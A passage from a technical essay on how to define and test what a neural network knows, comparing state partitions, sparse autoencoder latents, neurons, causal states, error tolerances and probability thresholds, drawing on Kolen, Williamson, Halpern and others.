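If we divide the states at x = 0.5 instead, the upper cell contains both x = 1 and x = 0.5. When the next topic is 0, these become 0.5 and 0.25, which lie in different cells, so the current cell and the input do not determine the next cell. In the upper cell, the network knows that at least one of the last two topics was 1, but not which. If it then reads a 0 and stays in the upper cell, it knows that the topic just before the 0 was 1. The new message contained no information about that earlier topic, so the knowledge came from the part of x that the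 cells left out.

Adding a cut at x = 1 to the one at 0.5 repairs the grouping. A topic of 1 always leads to the top cell. A topic of 0 leads from the top cell to the middle one, and from the middle or bottom cell to the bottom one. The top cell means that the latest topic was 1, the middle cell that it was 0 and the one before it was 1, and the bottom cell that neither of the last two topics was 1. Two cells with a single cut at 1 also pass the test, so the test rules out some groupings but doesn't select just one.

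The repair works because each step halves the distance between two states. In the early 1990s, several research groups tried to extract finite-state machines from recurrent networks, which apply the same computation at every step of a sequence. A finite-state machine has a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. The groups clustered a network's states and treated each cluster as one state of the machine. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) showed how this fails when the distance between states grows.

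One of Kolen's examples is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and drops its whole part. If the cells are the three thirds of the interval, 0.1 and 0.2 start in the same cell, but one step later they are 0.2 and 0.4, in different cells. The rule is deterministic, but the machine appears to move at random to an observer who sees only the cells. Smaller cells only delay the problem, because two states 0.0005 apart are about half the interval apart after ten steps.

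Kolen found the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three state variables and an output that depends on the sign of one of them. He started it from 1,000 states within 0.01 of one another. The outputs all agreed at first and began to differ at step 7, and by step 50 the states had spread over the whole region the network can reach. Such data make it very hard to tell a random machine with few states from a deterministic one with many.

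His other objection is that the choice of cells can change what kind of machine a system seems to be. His example is a point moving around a circle at constant speed, not a network. An observer checks the point at regular intervals and writes "l" if it is on the left and "r" if it is on the right. The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l, with lengths that differ by at most one. If we collect the records for every possible speed, the runs can have any length. A finite-state machine cannot produce this collection because it would have to keep track of arbitrarily long runs to match them, but a context-free grammar, which is more powerful, can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, each record has three matching runs, and a context-free grammar cannot produce the collection either.

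The division of the circle is only partly responsible for the more complex languages. According to Kolen, a single speed produces at most three different patterns when the circle has two regions and at most seven when it has three, and a finite-state machine can handle any finite list of patterns. The more complex languages appear only when the collection includes every speed, which is a choice of run space.

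Kolen describes two ways around his objections. Zeng and colleagues replaced the continuous states with a step function, so the network could only be in a finite number of states. Das and Mozer built the clustering into the network during training. In both cases the cells are part of the mechanism, so an observer does not have to choose them. But both methods change the network, and they do not show what cells an ordinary network has.

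Bins, clusters and probe sides usually fail the test for a language model, even without the kind of growth that Kolen describes. The model's next activations depend on the cache, and the cell of one vector leaves out most of its contents.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another, larger network. It approximates a vector of activations x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b and the directions dᵢ are fixed and the fᵢ, called latents, are non-negative numbers. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing x and the number or size of the nonzero latents, so most latents are zero for any one input. Many latents respond to a recognisable subject, and one way to define cells is to group activations that have the same set of latents above zero.

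Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the true units of a model's computation. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and two trained on a Gemma model.

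One experiment tested whether a smaller autoencoder was complete by inserting latents from a larger one. Some of these duplicated latents the smaller autoencoder already had and made the reconstruction worse. Others improved it, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing something. For example, the GPT-2 autoencoder with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the autoencoder with 768 latents had nothing similar. The smaller autoencoder's error was 3.29 on text where this latent was active, against 2.70 elsewhere.

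To test whether latents are atomic, researchers trained a smaller autoencoder, with only 2,304 latents, on the latent directions of one with 49,152. The smaller autoencoder represented each direction as a combination of four of its own latents on average. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein down into latents for science, famous people, astronomy and German, among others. Given explanations of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five descriptions 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These decompositions are rough, though, because the smaller autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

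The two failures have different consequences for knowledge. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder has six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as blue squares, because training rewards using one latent per input instead of two. If the local state is the whole pattern of active latents, both autoencoders divide the inputs into the same nine cells, so the network knows the same facts under either. If the local state is a single latent, the facts it knows depend on the autoencoder. The "blue" latent always shows whether the object is blue. The "blue square" latent shows the colour and the shape when it is active, but when it is inactive it rules out only one of the nine combinations, much like the single cut at 2.005.

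Even if we group activations by the whole pattern of active latents, an incomplete dictionary may merge inputs that a larger one separates. But this grouping would produce too many cells to be useful. Even 768 latents, with about 35 active at a time, allow more than 10^60 combinations. Most contexts would presumably have their own cell, as they would under exact matching. Researchers instead pick out a few latents that interest them, so their conclusion about what the network knows depends on the size of the dictionary and on which latents they pick. Leask and colleagues conclude that the right size depends on the task, but they studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, so they leave open whether canonical units exist.

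### Single neurons

Unlike latents, neurons are part of the network itself. Each layer has a block that applies a non-linear function to each number separately, and the neurons are the units in that block. This makes them a special set of coordinates, because replacing them with arbitrary mixtures of themselves would change what the network computes. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

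Recent work has revived the use of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions of a model's computation in terms of neurons can be as sparse as those in terms of autoencoder latents. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two.

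Cammarata also retrained an image-recognition network whose last layer had once seemed impossible to interpret. With changes to the architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and in larger versions they divided into specific kinds. Dictionary size has a similar effect on autoencoders. However, a researcher can choose between autoencoders of different sizes to describe the same network, whereas changing the network's size produces a different network, which can be expected to know different things.

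The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much weak activations matter in another Qwen model, which sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in these blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile of their usual range or below the 3rd. This suggests dividing each neuron's range into three cells: strongly positive, strongly negative and everything between.

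The result depends on model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons that had to stay active on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. We must therefore record the states of more neurons in larger models if we want cells that preserve the model's behaviour.

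We still have to choose a cut-off before a neuron defines any cells, and Cammarata says the 90% figure varies with this choice. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to stories of other voyages or to steam engines. Activation above a high cut-off may establish that the text is about the Titanic, while activation above a lower one establishes only that the text concerns one of these subjects. Cammarata opposes using the same cut-off for every neuron and would rather trust the range each neuron has learned, which percentiles do not capture.

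Research at Anthropic examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers.

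This is good evidence that neurons are natural units of what a model does, but knowledge depends on the situations in which a neuron is active. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both in questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output has a single clear meaning, but if its state is the local state, the network does not know whether the text is about computer security or the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the cell of one neuron will seldom be enough for knowledge of a fact.

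The evidence that autoencoders do not find canonical units therefore does not apply to neurons, which are better candidates for the right coordinates. However, choosing coordinates does not by itself determine the boundaries between cells.

### Cells defined by what the network does

We can also group states by the network's own behaviour. If a language model always takes the most probable token, we put two states in the same cell when they lead to the same next token. In the small network, this grouping gives the cut at 1. The cells contain exactly the information needed to determine the next token, so Moses's theorem applies, and the model knows every necessary condition for the token it chooses.

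For the same reason, they carry almost no other information. The 10,000 passages that ended with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" would all fall in the cell for "dog". The passages may continue in completely different ways after that word, so the current cell and the next token do not determine the next cell.

Some systems are designed to have only a few possible outputs. A network in a vehicle might turn a camera image into one of three reports, "near", "middle" or "far", which another program uses to steer. In research on verification (proving properties of a system mathematically), Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the outputs of such a network to divide the environment into regions, each containing all the situations that produce the same report. If the report is the local state, the system knows that an obstacle is within 10 metres when this is true throughout the region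 for "near". If even one image makes the network report "near" when the road is clear, the system no longer knows this. The method suits facts about the environment that matter for the next action, but it doesn't show what the network's inner layers distinguish.

A stricter grouping by output puts two contexts in the same cell exactly when the model chooses the same next token after both, whatever text we append to both. Kolen points out that automata theory likewise treats two states as the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs.

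This grouping always passes the test for the next cell. Suppose the contexts x and y share a cell, and append the token a to both. For any text w that could follow xa and ya, the model chooses the same token after xaw and yaw, because aw is a continuation of both x and y. So xa and ya share a cell too. This is also the coarsest grouping that passes the test and determines the chosen token. In any other such grouping, two contexts in the same cell still share a cell after the same text is appended to both, so the model chooses the same token after each. They therefore share a cell in this grouping too.

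Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm uses this idea to learn a finite-state machine. It tests the machine on particular strings, groups strings that no tested continuation separates, and splits a group when it finds a counterexample. Applied to a network, it would need only the network's outputs, not clusters of activations, so it would avoid Kolen's problem with the choice of boundaries. But a finite number of tests can prove only that two contexts are different, not that they are the same.

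The grouping also depends on which continuations are possible. Suppose the small network receives a further number c after the message and outputs 1 if h + c is above 1. If c is always 0, only the topic affects the output, and there are two cells. If c can also be 0.995 or −1.005, each of the four inputs has its own cell. Adding 0.995 to h = 0 and h = 0.01 gives 0.995 and 1.005, which are on opposite sides of the threshold, and adding −1.005 to h = 2 and h = 2.01 gives the same two sums. The network then knows the sender, because for either topic there is a possible later input that would make the output depend on the sender.

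For a capable language model, such an input nearly always exists. If two contexts differ in one word, we can ask what that word was at the end of each, and the model will often answer correctly. Even when it can't, there are so many possible continuations that some may leave its top two tokens almost tied, so that a tiny difference decides between them. The cells then come close to containing one context each. Exact matching gives the same result, but for a model that answers correctly, the result now depends on something the model can do.

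### Causal states

Choosing the most probable token discards how probable it was. Keeping the probabilities gives the causal states of computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store information. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) considers a process that produces a sequence of symbols at random according to fixed probabilities. Two histories belong to the same causal state if and only if each possible future is as probable after one as after the other.

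In a process where a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is followed by either symbol with equal probability, only the last symbol matters for the future. The process therefore has two causal states, one for all histories ending in 0 and one for all histories ending in 1. It is in the first state two thirds of the time.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no other grouping of histories predicts the future better than this one. Any grouping that predicts equally well must keep different causal states in separate cells, apart from histories of probability zero, because a cell that mixed two causal states would combine two different predictions. The causal states therefore need the least memory of all the groupings that predict this well, measured by the average number of bits it takes to specify the current state. In the example this is about 0.92 bits. No other such grouping needs so little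 memory, again apart from differences on histories of probability zero.

Causal states also pass the test for the next cell. If every future has the same probability after either of two histories, then so do the next symbol s and s followed by any text w. Dividing the probability of s followed by w by the probability of s gives the probability of w after s, which is therefore the same for both histories. The two histories still share a causal state after s. More recently, *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) uses the same construction to describe an agent together with its surroundings.

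This is the strongest candidate for a grouping that nobody has to choose, but it may not group anything. We can replace the threshold in the small network with a smooth function, so that the output is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(1−h)).

| Input | h | Output with the threshold | Probability of 1 with the smooth function |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.269 |
| (0,1) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.271 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
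| (1,1) | 2.01 | 1 | 0.733 |

With the threshold, there are two predicted futures, and the network knows the topic. With the smooth function, there are four, and the network knows both bits, although the probabilities for the two senders differ by only 0.002. A transformer is like the network with the smooth function. Hu and colleagues proved that, in exact arithmetic, different contexts almost surely give different next-token probabilities. If the model's own probabilities define the futures, every context is therefore its own causal state, and the verdicts are the same as with exact matching.

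The problem predates language models and arises even for quite simple processes. According to *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017), grouping pasts of a fixed length in this way often merges none of them. Suppose a process has three hidden states, and an observer sees only the symbols it produces. The best the observer can do is keep a probability for each hidden state and update all three after every symbol. In general, each new history gives new probabilities, and the causal states are these combinations of probabilities. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes infinite sets of causal states as the usual case when the current hidden state and the symbol do not determine the next hidden state. In one example with three hidden states, the combinations form a fractal, a triangle with ever smaller triangular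 holes. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) adds that when a process has uncountably many such states, the memory needed to specify one becomes infinite, and proposes measuring how fast it grows instead.

We could also define the futures by the probabilities of text in the world instead of the model's own, and there is evidence that trained networks track these probabilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next symbol of processes with hidden states. They found the observer's probabilities for the hidden states in the activations, arranged in the predicted shape even when that shape was a fractal. The activations also carried information about the whole future, although training rewarded only predicting the next symbol. The causal states of the data can therefore be part of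 what a network learns. But when they form a fractal with infinitely many states, grouping histories by causal state still merges few of them or none. Ordinary text has the same difficulty, since a later sentence can refer back to any earlier one, and the possible continuations rarely all have the same probabilities after two different documents.

One response is to predict less. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that their states are optimal for predicting futures of all lengths, and that someone who needs only the next few symbols could use fewer states. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore begin with an observer who chooses which variables to measure. This choice defines a first partition of the system's states, but the current cell may be a poor predictor of later cells. The observer then refines the partition until the current cell contains all the information from the past that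 helps to predict the measurements. For each starting partition, the system's dynamics determine a unique coarsest partition of this kind.

The observer chooses what to measure, and the dynamics then determine which further cuts are needed. In the network with the running number x, measuring only whether x is at least 0.5 requires a further cut at 1, while measuring whether x is at least 1 requires no further cut.

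For a language model, the starting measurement might be whether the model refuses a request. A yes-or-no measurement can produce useful cells. If the measurement is instead the probability of refusing, contexts will again differ by tiny amounts, and the refinement will separate nearly all of them.

Shalizi and Moore also propose a way to compare partitions that each predict their own future. They divide the information a state gives about the future by the memory needed to specify the state. For a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure, the internal energy takes 33.3 bits to specify, and 28.9 of these help to predict its value a millisecond later, a ratio of 0.87. Over the same time, the ratio for the exact positions and speeds of the molecules is almost 0. Over a nanosecond, the ratio is near 1 for the energy and 0.5 for the molecules. By this standard, the coarse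 description is better on both time scales.

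## Using closeness or probability in place of exact matching

Using a tolerance avoids the boundaries that come with dividing states into cells. We choose a distance d and count two points as indistinguishable if the agent's states at those points are at most d apart.

The definition of knowledge is otherwise unchanged, so the agent knows a fact if every state where the fact is false is more than d away. In the small network, the nearest state with a different sender is 0.01 away on every input, so the network knows the sender if d is less than 0.01. The nearest state with a different topic is 1.99 or 2 away, so it knows the topic on every input if d is less than 1.99. Using distance has two advantages over bins. Adding a constant to every value of h doesn't change what the network knows, and reducing d never removes knowledge of a ground fact, for the same reason that a finer view never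 does.

### A network that does not know that it knows

The disadvantage of a tolerance is that closeness is not transitive. Suppose that the topic is always 0, the sender can be 0, 1 or 2, and the sender's coefficient is 0.04, so the network's state is 0, 0.04 or 0.08. Let d be 0.05, and consider the fact that the sender is not 2, which is false only at 0.08.

| State | States within 0.05 | Does the network know that the sender is not 2? | Does it know that it knows? |
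|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.04 | yes | no |
| 0.04 | 0, 0.04, 0.08 | no | no |
| 0.08 | 0.04, 0.08 | no | no |

At 0 the network knows the fact, because the fact also holds at 0.04. At 0.04 it does not know the fact, because 0.08, where the fact is false, is within the tolerance. Since the network at 0 cannot distinguish its state from 0.04, it does not know that it knows the fact. The law that an agent knows when it does not know something also fails. The network at 0.04 cannot distinguish its state from 0, where it knows the fact, so it does not know that it lacks this knowledge.

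The other S5 laws still hold. The network knows only truths, because every state is at distance 0 from itself. It also knows whatever follows from what it knows.

Williamson (2013) proves in *Very Improbable Knowing* that whenever indistinguishability is not transitive, an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. Suppose an agent cannot distinguish x from y or y from z, but can distinguish x from z. At x, it knows that it is at one of the points it cannot distinguish from x. At y, it does not know this, because it might be at z. An agent at x might, for all it knows, be at y, so it does not know that it knows this.

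The original small network does not have this problem when d = 0.05, because its four states form two close pairs that are far apart. The problem does occur when d = 1.995. The network then knows the topic at h = 0, but it cannot distinguish that state from h = 0.01, where it does not know the topic because h = 2 is only 1.99 away.

We could restore transitivity by counting two states as the same whenever a chain of small steps connects them. This would merge 0, 0.04 and 0.08, and the network would no longer know anything about the sender. A language model has so many possible contexts that such chains might connect a large share of them. *A Non-Standard Semantics for Inexact Knowledge with Introspection*, by Bonnay and Égré, instead changes the definition of knowledge so that both laws about an agent's knowledge of its own knowledge hold without a transitive relation.

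The conclusion of Moses's theorem also fails. Suppose the network outputs 1 only if its state is above 0.06. The sender being 2 is then a necessary condition for outputting 1. But at 0.08 the network does not know that the sender is 2, because the tolerance makes 0.08 indistinguishable from 0.04, which can occur when the sender is not 2. The theorem requires the agent to act the same way at indistinguishable points, but this network acts on the exact number, including differences within the tolerance.

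### Williamson's margins for error and Halpern's reply

Williamson does not regard the failure as a defect, because he thinks human knowledge has this structure whenever it depends on limited powers of perception. One of his examples is an unmarked dial with a single hand that can point in many directions. Someone looking from a distance can tell roughly where the hand points, but cannot tell neighbouring positions apart. She needs a margin for error, so anything she knows about the hand's position must also be true at all positions close to the actual one.

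Suppose a woman looking at a dial can tell where the hand is only to within 5 positions. If the hand is at position 20, she knows that it is between 15 and 25. If it were at 21, she would know only that it was between 16 and 26, so she would not know that it was between 15 and 25. She knows that it is between 15 and 25 only if it is at exactly 20, which is one of 11 positions she cannot rule out. If these are equally likely, the probability, given her evidence, that she knows this is 1/11. With a finer dial and the same eyesight, this probability can be as close to 0 as we like.

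In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, Halpern (2018) argues that indistinguishability can be transitive after all. People cannot taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but they can easily taste a thousand. Halpern models this with a robot that has a sweetness sensor. The sensor divides the number of grains by ten and rounds down, with an error of up to 4 grains, so one cup can give two neighbouring readings on different occasions. The robot therefore reports that two cups are equally sweet if their readings differ by at most one.

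Cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains always give the readings 0, 1 and 2. The robot reports that the first two cups are equally sweet and that the last two are equally sweet, but that the first and last are not, so its reports are not transitive. But its local state is the reading, and having the same reading is a transitive relation, so all the S5 laws hold.

Williamson's argument assumes that someone who faces exactly n things never knows that there are not n − 1. Halpern's robot is a counterexample. When the cup holds 16 grains, the error can raise the reading to 2. Only cups with 16 to 33 grains can give that reading, so a robot that reads 2 knows that there are not 15 grains, even when there are exactly 16.

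Baltag and van Benthem, in *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Imprecise Observation*, make the same point with a bathroom scale that is accurate to 0.1 kg. Suppose it shows 82 kg and the true weight is 81.9 kg. The person on the scale knows that the weight is between 81.9 and 82.1 kg, so they can rule out 81.8 kg, although this is only 0.1 kg from the truth. Baltag and van Benthem call the mistake in the margin principle a "Centering Fallacy", because the principle assumes that the true value lies in the middle of the measured range.

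Williamson also has a model that separates the real position of the hand from its apparent position, which the observer knows exactly. If the two agree, she knows the real position to within the margin. If they differ, the range widens by the difference on each side, so it always includes the real position. With a margin of 5 and an apparent position of 20, she knows that the hand is between 15 and 25 if it really is at 20, but only that it is between 10 and 30 if it is at 25. When the hand is at 20, she cannot rule out that it is at 25, so again she may know something without knowing that she knows it.

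Halpern and Williamson disagree because Halpern limits the size of errors and Williamson does not. Halpern's sensor is never wrong by more than 4 grains, so the reading alone determines a range that must contain the true value. Williamson allows errors of any size, so the only range based on the apparent position alone that must contain the real position is the whole dial. He therefore makes what the observer knows depend on the real position as well. The runs account doesn't allow this, because in it an agent with the same local state knows the same facts. If errors are unlimited, the agent knows almost nothing under that account, as in the small network with Gaussian noise.

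For a network with limited errors, Halpern's approach is simpler: we keep exact matching and include the errors in the possible runs. We did this for the small network when each reading of h had an error of at most 0.02. That network knew the sender at some readings, and it always knew whether it knew the sender. If we instead used exact values of h with a tolerance of 0.02, it would never know the sender.

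### Robots and intruders

Engineers who reason about what a system can know have based their tolerances on measuring instruments. In *Applications of a logic of knowledge to motion planning under uncertainty*, Brafman, Latombe and colleagues (1997) asked whether a robot with imprecise movements and sensors can have a stopping rule that is both sound, meaning the robot stops only in the goal region, and complete, meaning it does not miss the goal.

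Suppose a robot moves along a track one position at a time, starting from 0, and its goal is any position from 2 to 4. At each position its sensor gives a reading that is wrong by at most 1. If the robot stops only when the reading is 3, it can stop only at 2, 3 or 4, so the rule is sound. But the readings at 2, 3 and 4 could be 2, 4 and 5, and then the robot passes the goal without stopping.

If it stops at any reading of 3 or more, it always stops by position 4, because the reading there is at least 3. It cannot stop before position 2, so this rule is sound and complete.

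Both rules fit the instruction "stop when you know that you are at the goal". Under the first rule, the robot can reach position 5, so a reading of 4 does not let it know that it is at the goal, but under the second rule it never reaches position 5, so the same reading does let it know. Brafman and colleagues found that the best sound rules are a natural example of programs in which the instruction to act on knowledge has more than one consistent interpretation.

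In computer security, a system is opaque if an intruder who watches its outputs can never be sure that it is in a secret state. For every run that leads to a secret state, there must be another that leads to a non-secret state and produces the same outputs. In *On Approximate Opacity of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yin and Zamani (2019) weakened this condition for systems whose outputs are physical signals, such as temperatures. The two runs' outputs need only be within a distance δ of each other at every step.

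In their example, a system has four states, A, B, C and D, with outputs 0.2, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.35. It starts in A or B, and only B is secret. If δ is 0, an output of 0.1 reveals the secret at once. If δ is 0.05, the intruder can still learn the secret from some sequences of outputs, such as 0.1, 0.35, 0.1, which only a run that ends in B can match. If δ is 0.1, the intruder can never be sure that the system is currently in B. Hiding whether it started in B requires a δ of at least 0.15.

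Closeness is not transitive, which makes such systems harder to check. Under exact matching, an algorithm can track the set of states that fit the outputs so far. Yin and Zamani's algorithms must also track the system's actual state, because it determines which other states count as close.

δ represents the precision of the intruder's instruments, and *Secure-by-Construction Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes approximate opacity as a security guarantee relative to that precision. An engineer can calculate the smallest δ that protects the secret, rather than choosing one in advance, and then ask whether any likely intruder measures more precisely. The same calculation works for the small network, which hides its sender from anyone who cannot measure h to within 0.01.

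### Where a tolerance for a network could come from

A robot's tolerance comes from its sensor's error, and an intruder's tolerance comes from measurement error. A network has no sensor between layers, because each layer receives the numbers the previous layer computed.

The closest equivalent in a neural network is rounding, which can give the same context slightly different activations on different occasions. Engineers can measure these differences, so a tolerance based on them would not be arbitrary. But they seem too small to make many contexts indistinguishable. Halpern's treatment also handles them better than a tolerance does, since we can include the variations in the run space and keep exact matching.

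Another option is to base the tolerance on how precisely the reader can measure the activations. This works if the reader receives them through a noisy channel. But a researcher or attacker with access to the computer's memory can copy every digit, so their tolerance would be 0.

We could also set the allowed difference between states to the largest change that doesn't affect the network's behaviour. In the small network, h has to change by 0.99 to cross the threshold from 0.01, by 1 from 0 or 2, and by 1.01 from 2.01. These distances are similar, but in a language model they could vary greatly between contexts, because in some contexts the top two tokens are almost tied. If we consider the probabilities instead of the chosen token, almost any change in the activations has some effect, so we need to decide how large an effect to ignore.

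Once we set d, we still have to choose how to measure distance, including which layer to use. Nikolaou and colleagues found that distances between contexts generally grow in later layers, so the same tolerance may merge two contexts in the first layer but separate them in a later one.

Another choice is the norm, the rule that turns the differences between two vectors into a single number. Suppose one pair of vectors with 4,096 coordinates differs by 0.01 in every coordinate, and another pair differs by 0.5 in one coordinate and nowhere else.

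| Norm | Small difference everywhere | One large difference |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in any coordinate | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Sum of all differences | 40.96 | 0.5 |

With d = 0.55, the largest-difference norm makes both pairs indistinguishable, whereas the other two norms separate the first pair.

As with bins, the scale matters, and here each coordinate has its own. Suppose the small network stores two numbers, 2t and 0.01s, and adds them in the next layer. We could instead store 2t and s, and have the next layer multiply s by 0.01 before adding. The output would be the same for every input. But two messages that differ only in their sender would be 1 apart instead of 0.01, so with d = 0.05 the network knows the sender in the second version and not in the first. Yin and Zamani avoid this problem because their description of the system includes the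 distance, and a difference between two temperatures has a physical meaning, whereas activations have no units.

### Knowledge as high probability

We can also use probability instead of closeness, and say that an agent knows a fact if the fact's probability, given the agent's local state, is at least some threshold, such as 0.95. This requires a probability for each run or set of runs, not just a list of possible runs.

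Suppose the four inputs of the small network are equally likely, and its local state is h plus Gaussian noise. The table shows the probabilities given a reading of 0.01.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Probability that the topic is 0 | Probability that the sender is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 0.01 | almost 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The figure of 0.62 comes from comparing how likely the reading is under each sender. The reading is exactly what sender 1 gives without noise, and it is 0.01, or one standard deviation of the noise, above what sender 0 gives. Gaussian noise makes an error of one standard deviation e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61 times as likely as no error, so the probability of sender 1 is 1/(1 + 0.61) ≈ 0.62. Topic 1 would require an error of at least 199 standard deviations.

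With a threshold of 0.95, the network therefore knows both the topic and the sender when the noise is 0.001, only the topic when it is 0.01, and neither when it is 1. Under exact matching, Gaussian noise of any size removed all this knowledge, so probability gives a much more sensible account of noisy activations.

When knowledge is defined by a probability threshold, the agent knows whether it knows a fact, because the fact's probability depends only on the agent's local state. But if the threshold is below 1, the agent can know something false, and it can fail to know what follows from what it knows. When knowledge is defined by a tolerance, so that a fact must hold at every point where the local state is close enough to the current one, the agent knows only truths and knows whatever follows from what it knows, but it may not know whether it knows.

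With noise of 0.01 and a reading of 0.035, the probability that the sender is 1 is about 0.953, so the network counts as knowing that the sender is 1. But a message from sender 0 occasionally produces the same reading, and the network then counts as knowing something false.

The other law fails when the network keeps its readings for several messages. Suppose the senders and the noise are independent across messages, and each reading is 0.035. For each message, the probability that the sender is 1 is 0.953, so the network knows that the sender is 1. The probability that two messages both have sender 1 is 0.953² ≈ 0.907, which is below the threshold, so the network knows each fact but not the two together. With ten messages, the probability falls to about 0.61. A higher threshold below 1 has the same problem once there are enough messages. A threshold of exactly 1 removes the problem, but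 then Gaussian noise again leaves the network with no knowledge of its input.

Anyone who uses a threshold must therefore check the conclusion itself, not just each fact that leads to it. This matters when a language model draws a conclusion from a long series of steps.

Williamson argues that such cases are not counterexamples to the law. Suppose a historian has carefully checked each of a hundred claims. Williamson holds that she may know every claim, and therefore know that all hundred are true, without knowing that she knows any of them. If the probability that she knows a given claim is 0.99 and the claims are independent, the probability that she knows all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. On his account, we mistake this low probability of knowing for a lack of knowledge. His solution requires that she can know something without knowing that she knows it, so it cannot be used with a threshold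 on the local state.

### Probability and the opponent in a bet

The probability of 0.62 is based on the assumption that everything except the reading is uncertain. Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, argue that no single probability space is right for every purpose, and that the choice depends on the opponent the agent would be betting against.

Suppose Alice tosses a fair coin and sees the result, but Bob does not. We could say that for Bob the probability of heads is 1/2. We could also say that the coin has already landed, so the probability is either 0 or 1 and Bob does not know which. The first answer suits a bet against someone who has not seen the coin, because Bob can bet on heads at even odds without expecting to lose. The second suits a bet against Alice, because she can offer the bet only when the coin shows tails, and Bob will then lose every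 time.

Their general method calculates the probability of a fact from what the agent and the opponent know together. The agent knows that the fact has a probability of at least 0.95 if the calculated probability is at least 0.95 at every point the agent cannot distinguish from the present one.

In the small network with noise of 0.01, the probability is 0.62 for an opponent who sees only the reading. An opponent who has seen the message knows the sender, so the probability of sender 1 is 0 or 1, and the network does not know which. The same is true of the topic, because a message with topic 1 could conceivably produce a reading of 0.01. Against this opponent, the threshold definition gives the same results as exact matching, and the network knows nothing about its input.

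The opponent may also choose when to bet. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times, and an agent without a clock bets that the latest toss was heads. At any fixed time, the probability of heads is 1/2. But an opponent who watches the tosses can wait for tails, and will fail to find it only if all ten tosses are heads, which has a probability of 1/1,024.

Finally, an opponent may control something that we have treated as random. We assumed that the small network's four inputs were equally likely. If one message in ten came from sender 1, the probability of sender 1 given a reading of 0.01 would be about 0.15. If nine in ten did, it would be about 0.94. We can estimate such frequencies for ordinary traffic, but an attacker who picks the sender to mislead the network need not follow any frequency.

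Halpern and Tuttle use a separate probability space for each choice of this kind, instead of assigning probabilities to the choices. The small network then has one space for each input, and only the noise is random. We can then say how often a rule makes mistakes, but not how likely it is that the sender is 1. Suppose a program reports sender 1 for messages on topic 0 whenever the reading is above 0.0344, where the probability reached 0.95 with equally likely inputs. A message from sender 0 will trigger a false report about 3 times in 10,000, and the attacker cannot raise that rate by sending more such messages.

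## Stating a knowledge claim and testing it

With the same weights and the same input, the small network has counted both as knowing its sender and as not knowing it. "The network knows the sender" therefore leaves out too much for anyone to check it. A complete claim has six parts: a fact, a point, the variables in the local state, a run space, a rule for when two states are the same, and a verdict. It takes this form:

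At the point x, the network knows (or does not know) the fact P, with the variables V as its local state, relative to the run space R and the sameness rule S.

On the input (1,0), after the computation, the network knows that the sender is 0 if the local state is h, all four inputs are possible, and only equal values of h count as the same. It no longer knows this if values of h within 0.05 of each other count as the same. If the rule for knowing is a probability threshold, the possible runs must have probabilities, and the claim must also state what the opponent in the bet knows.

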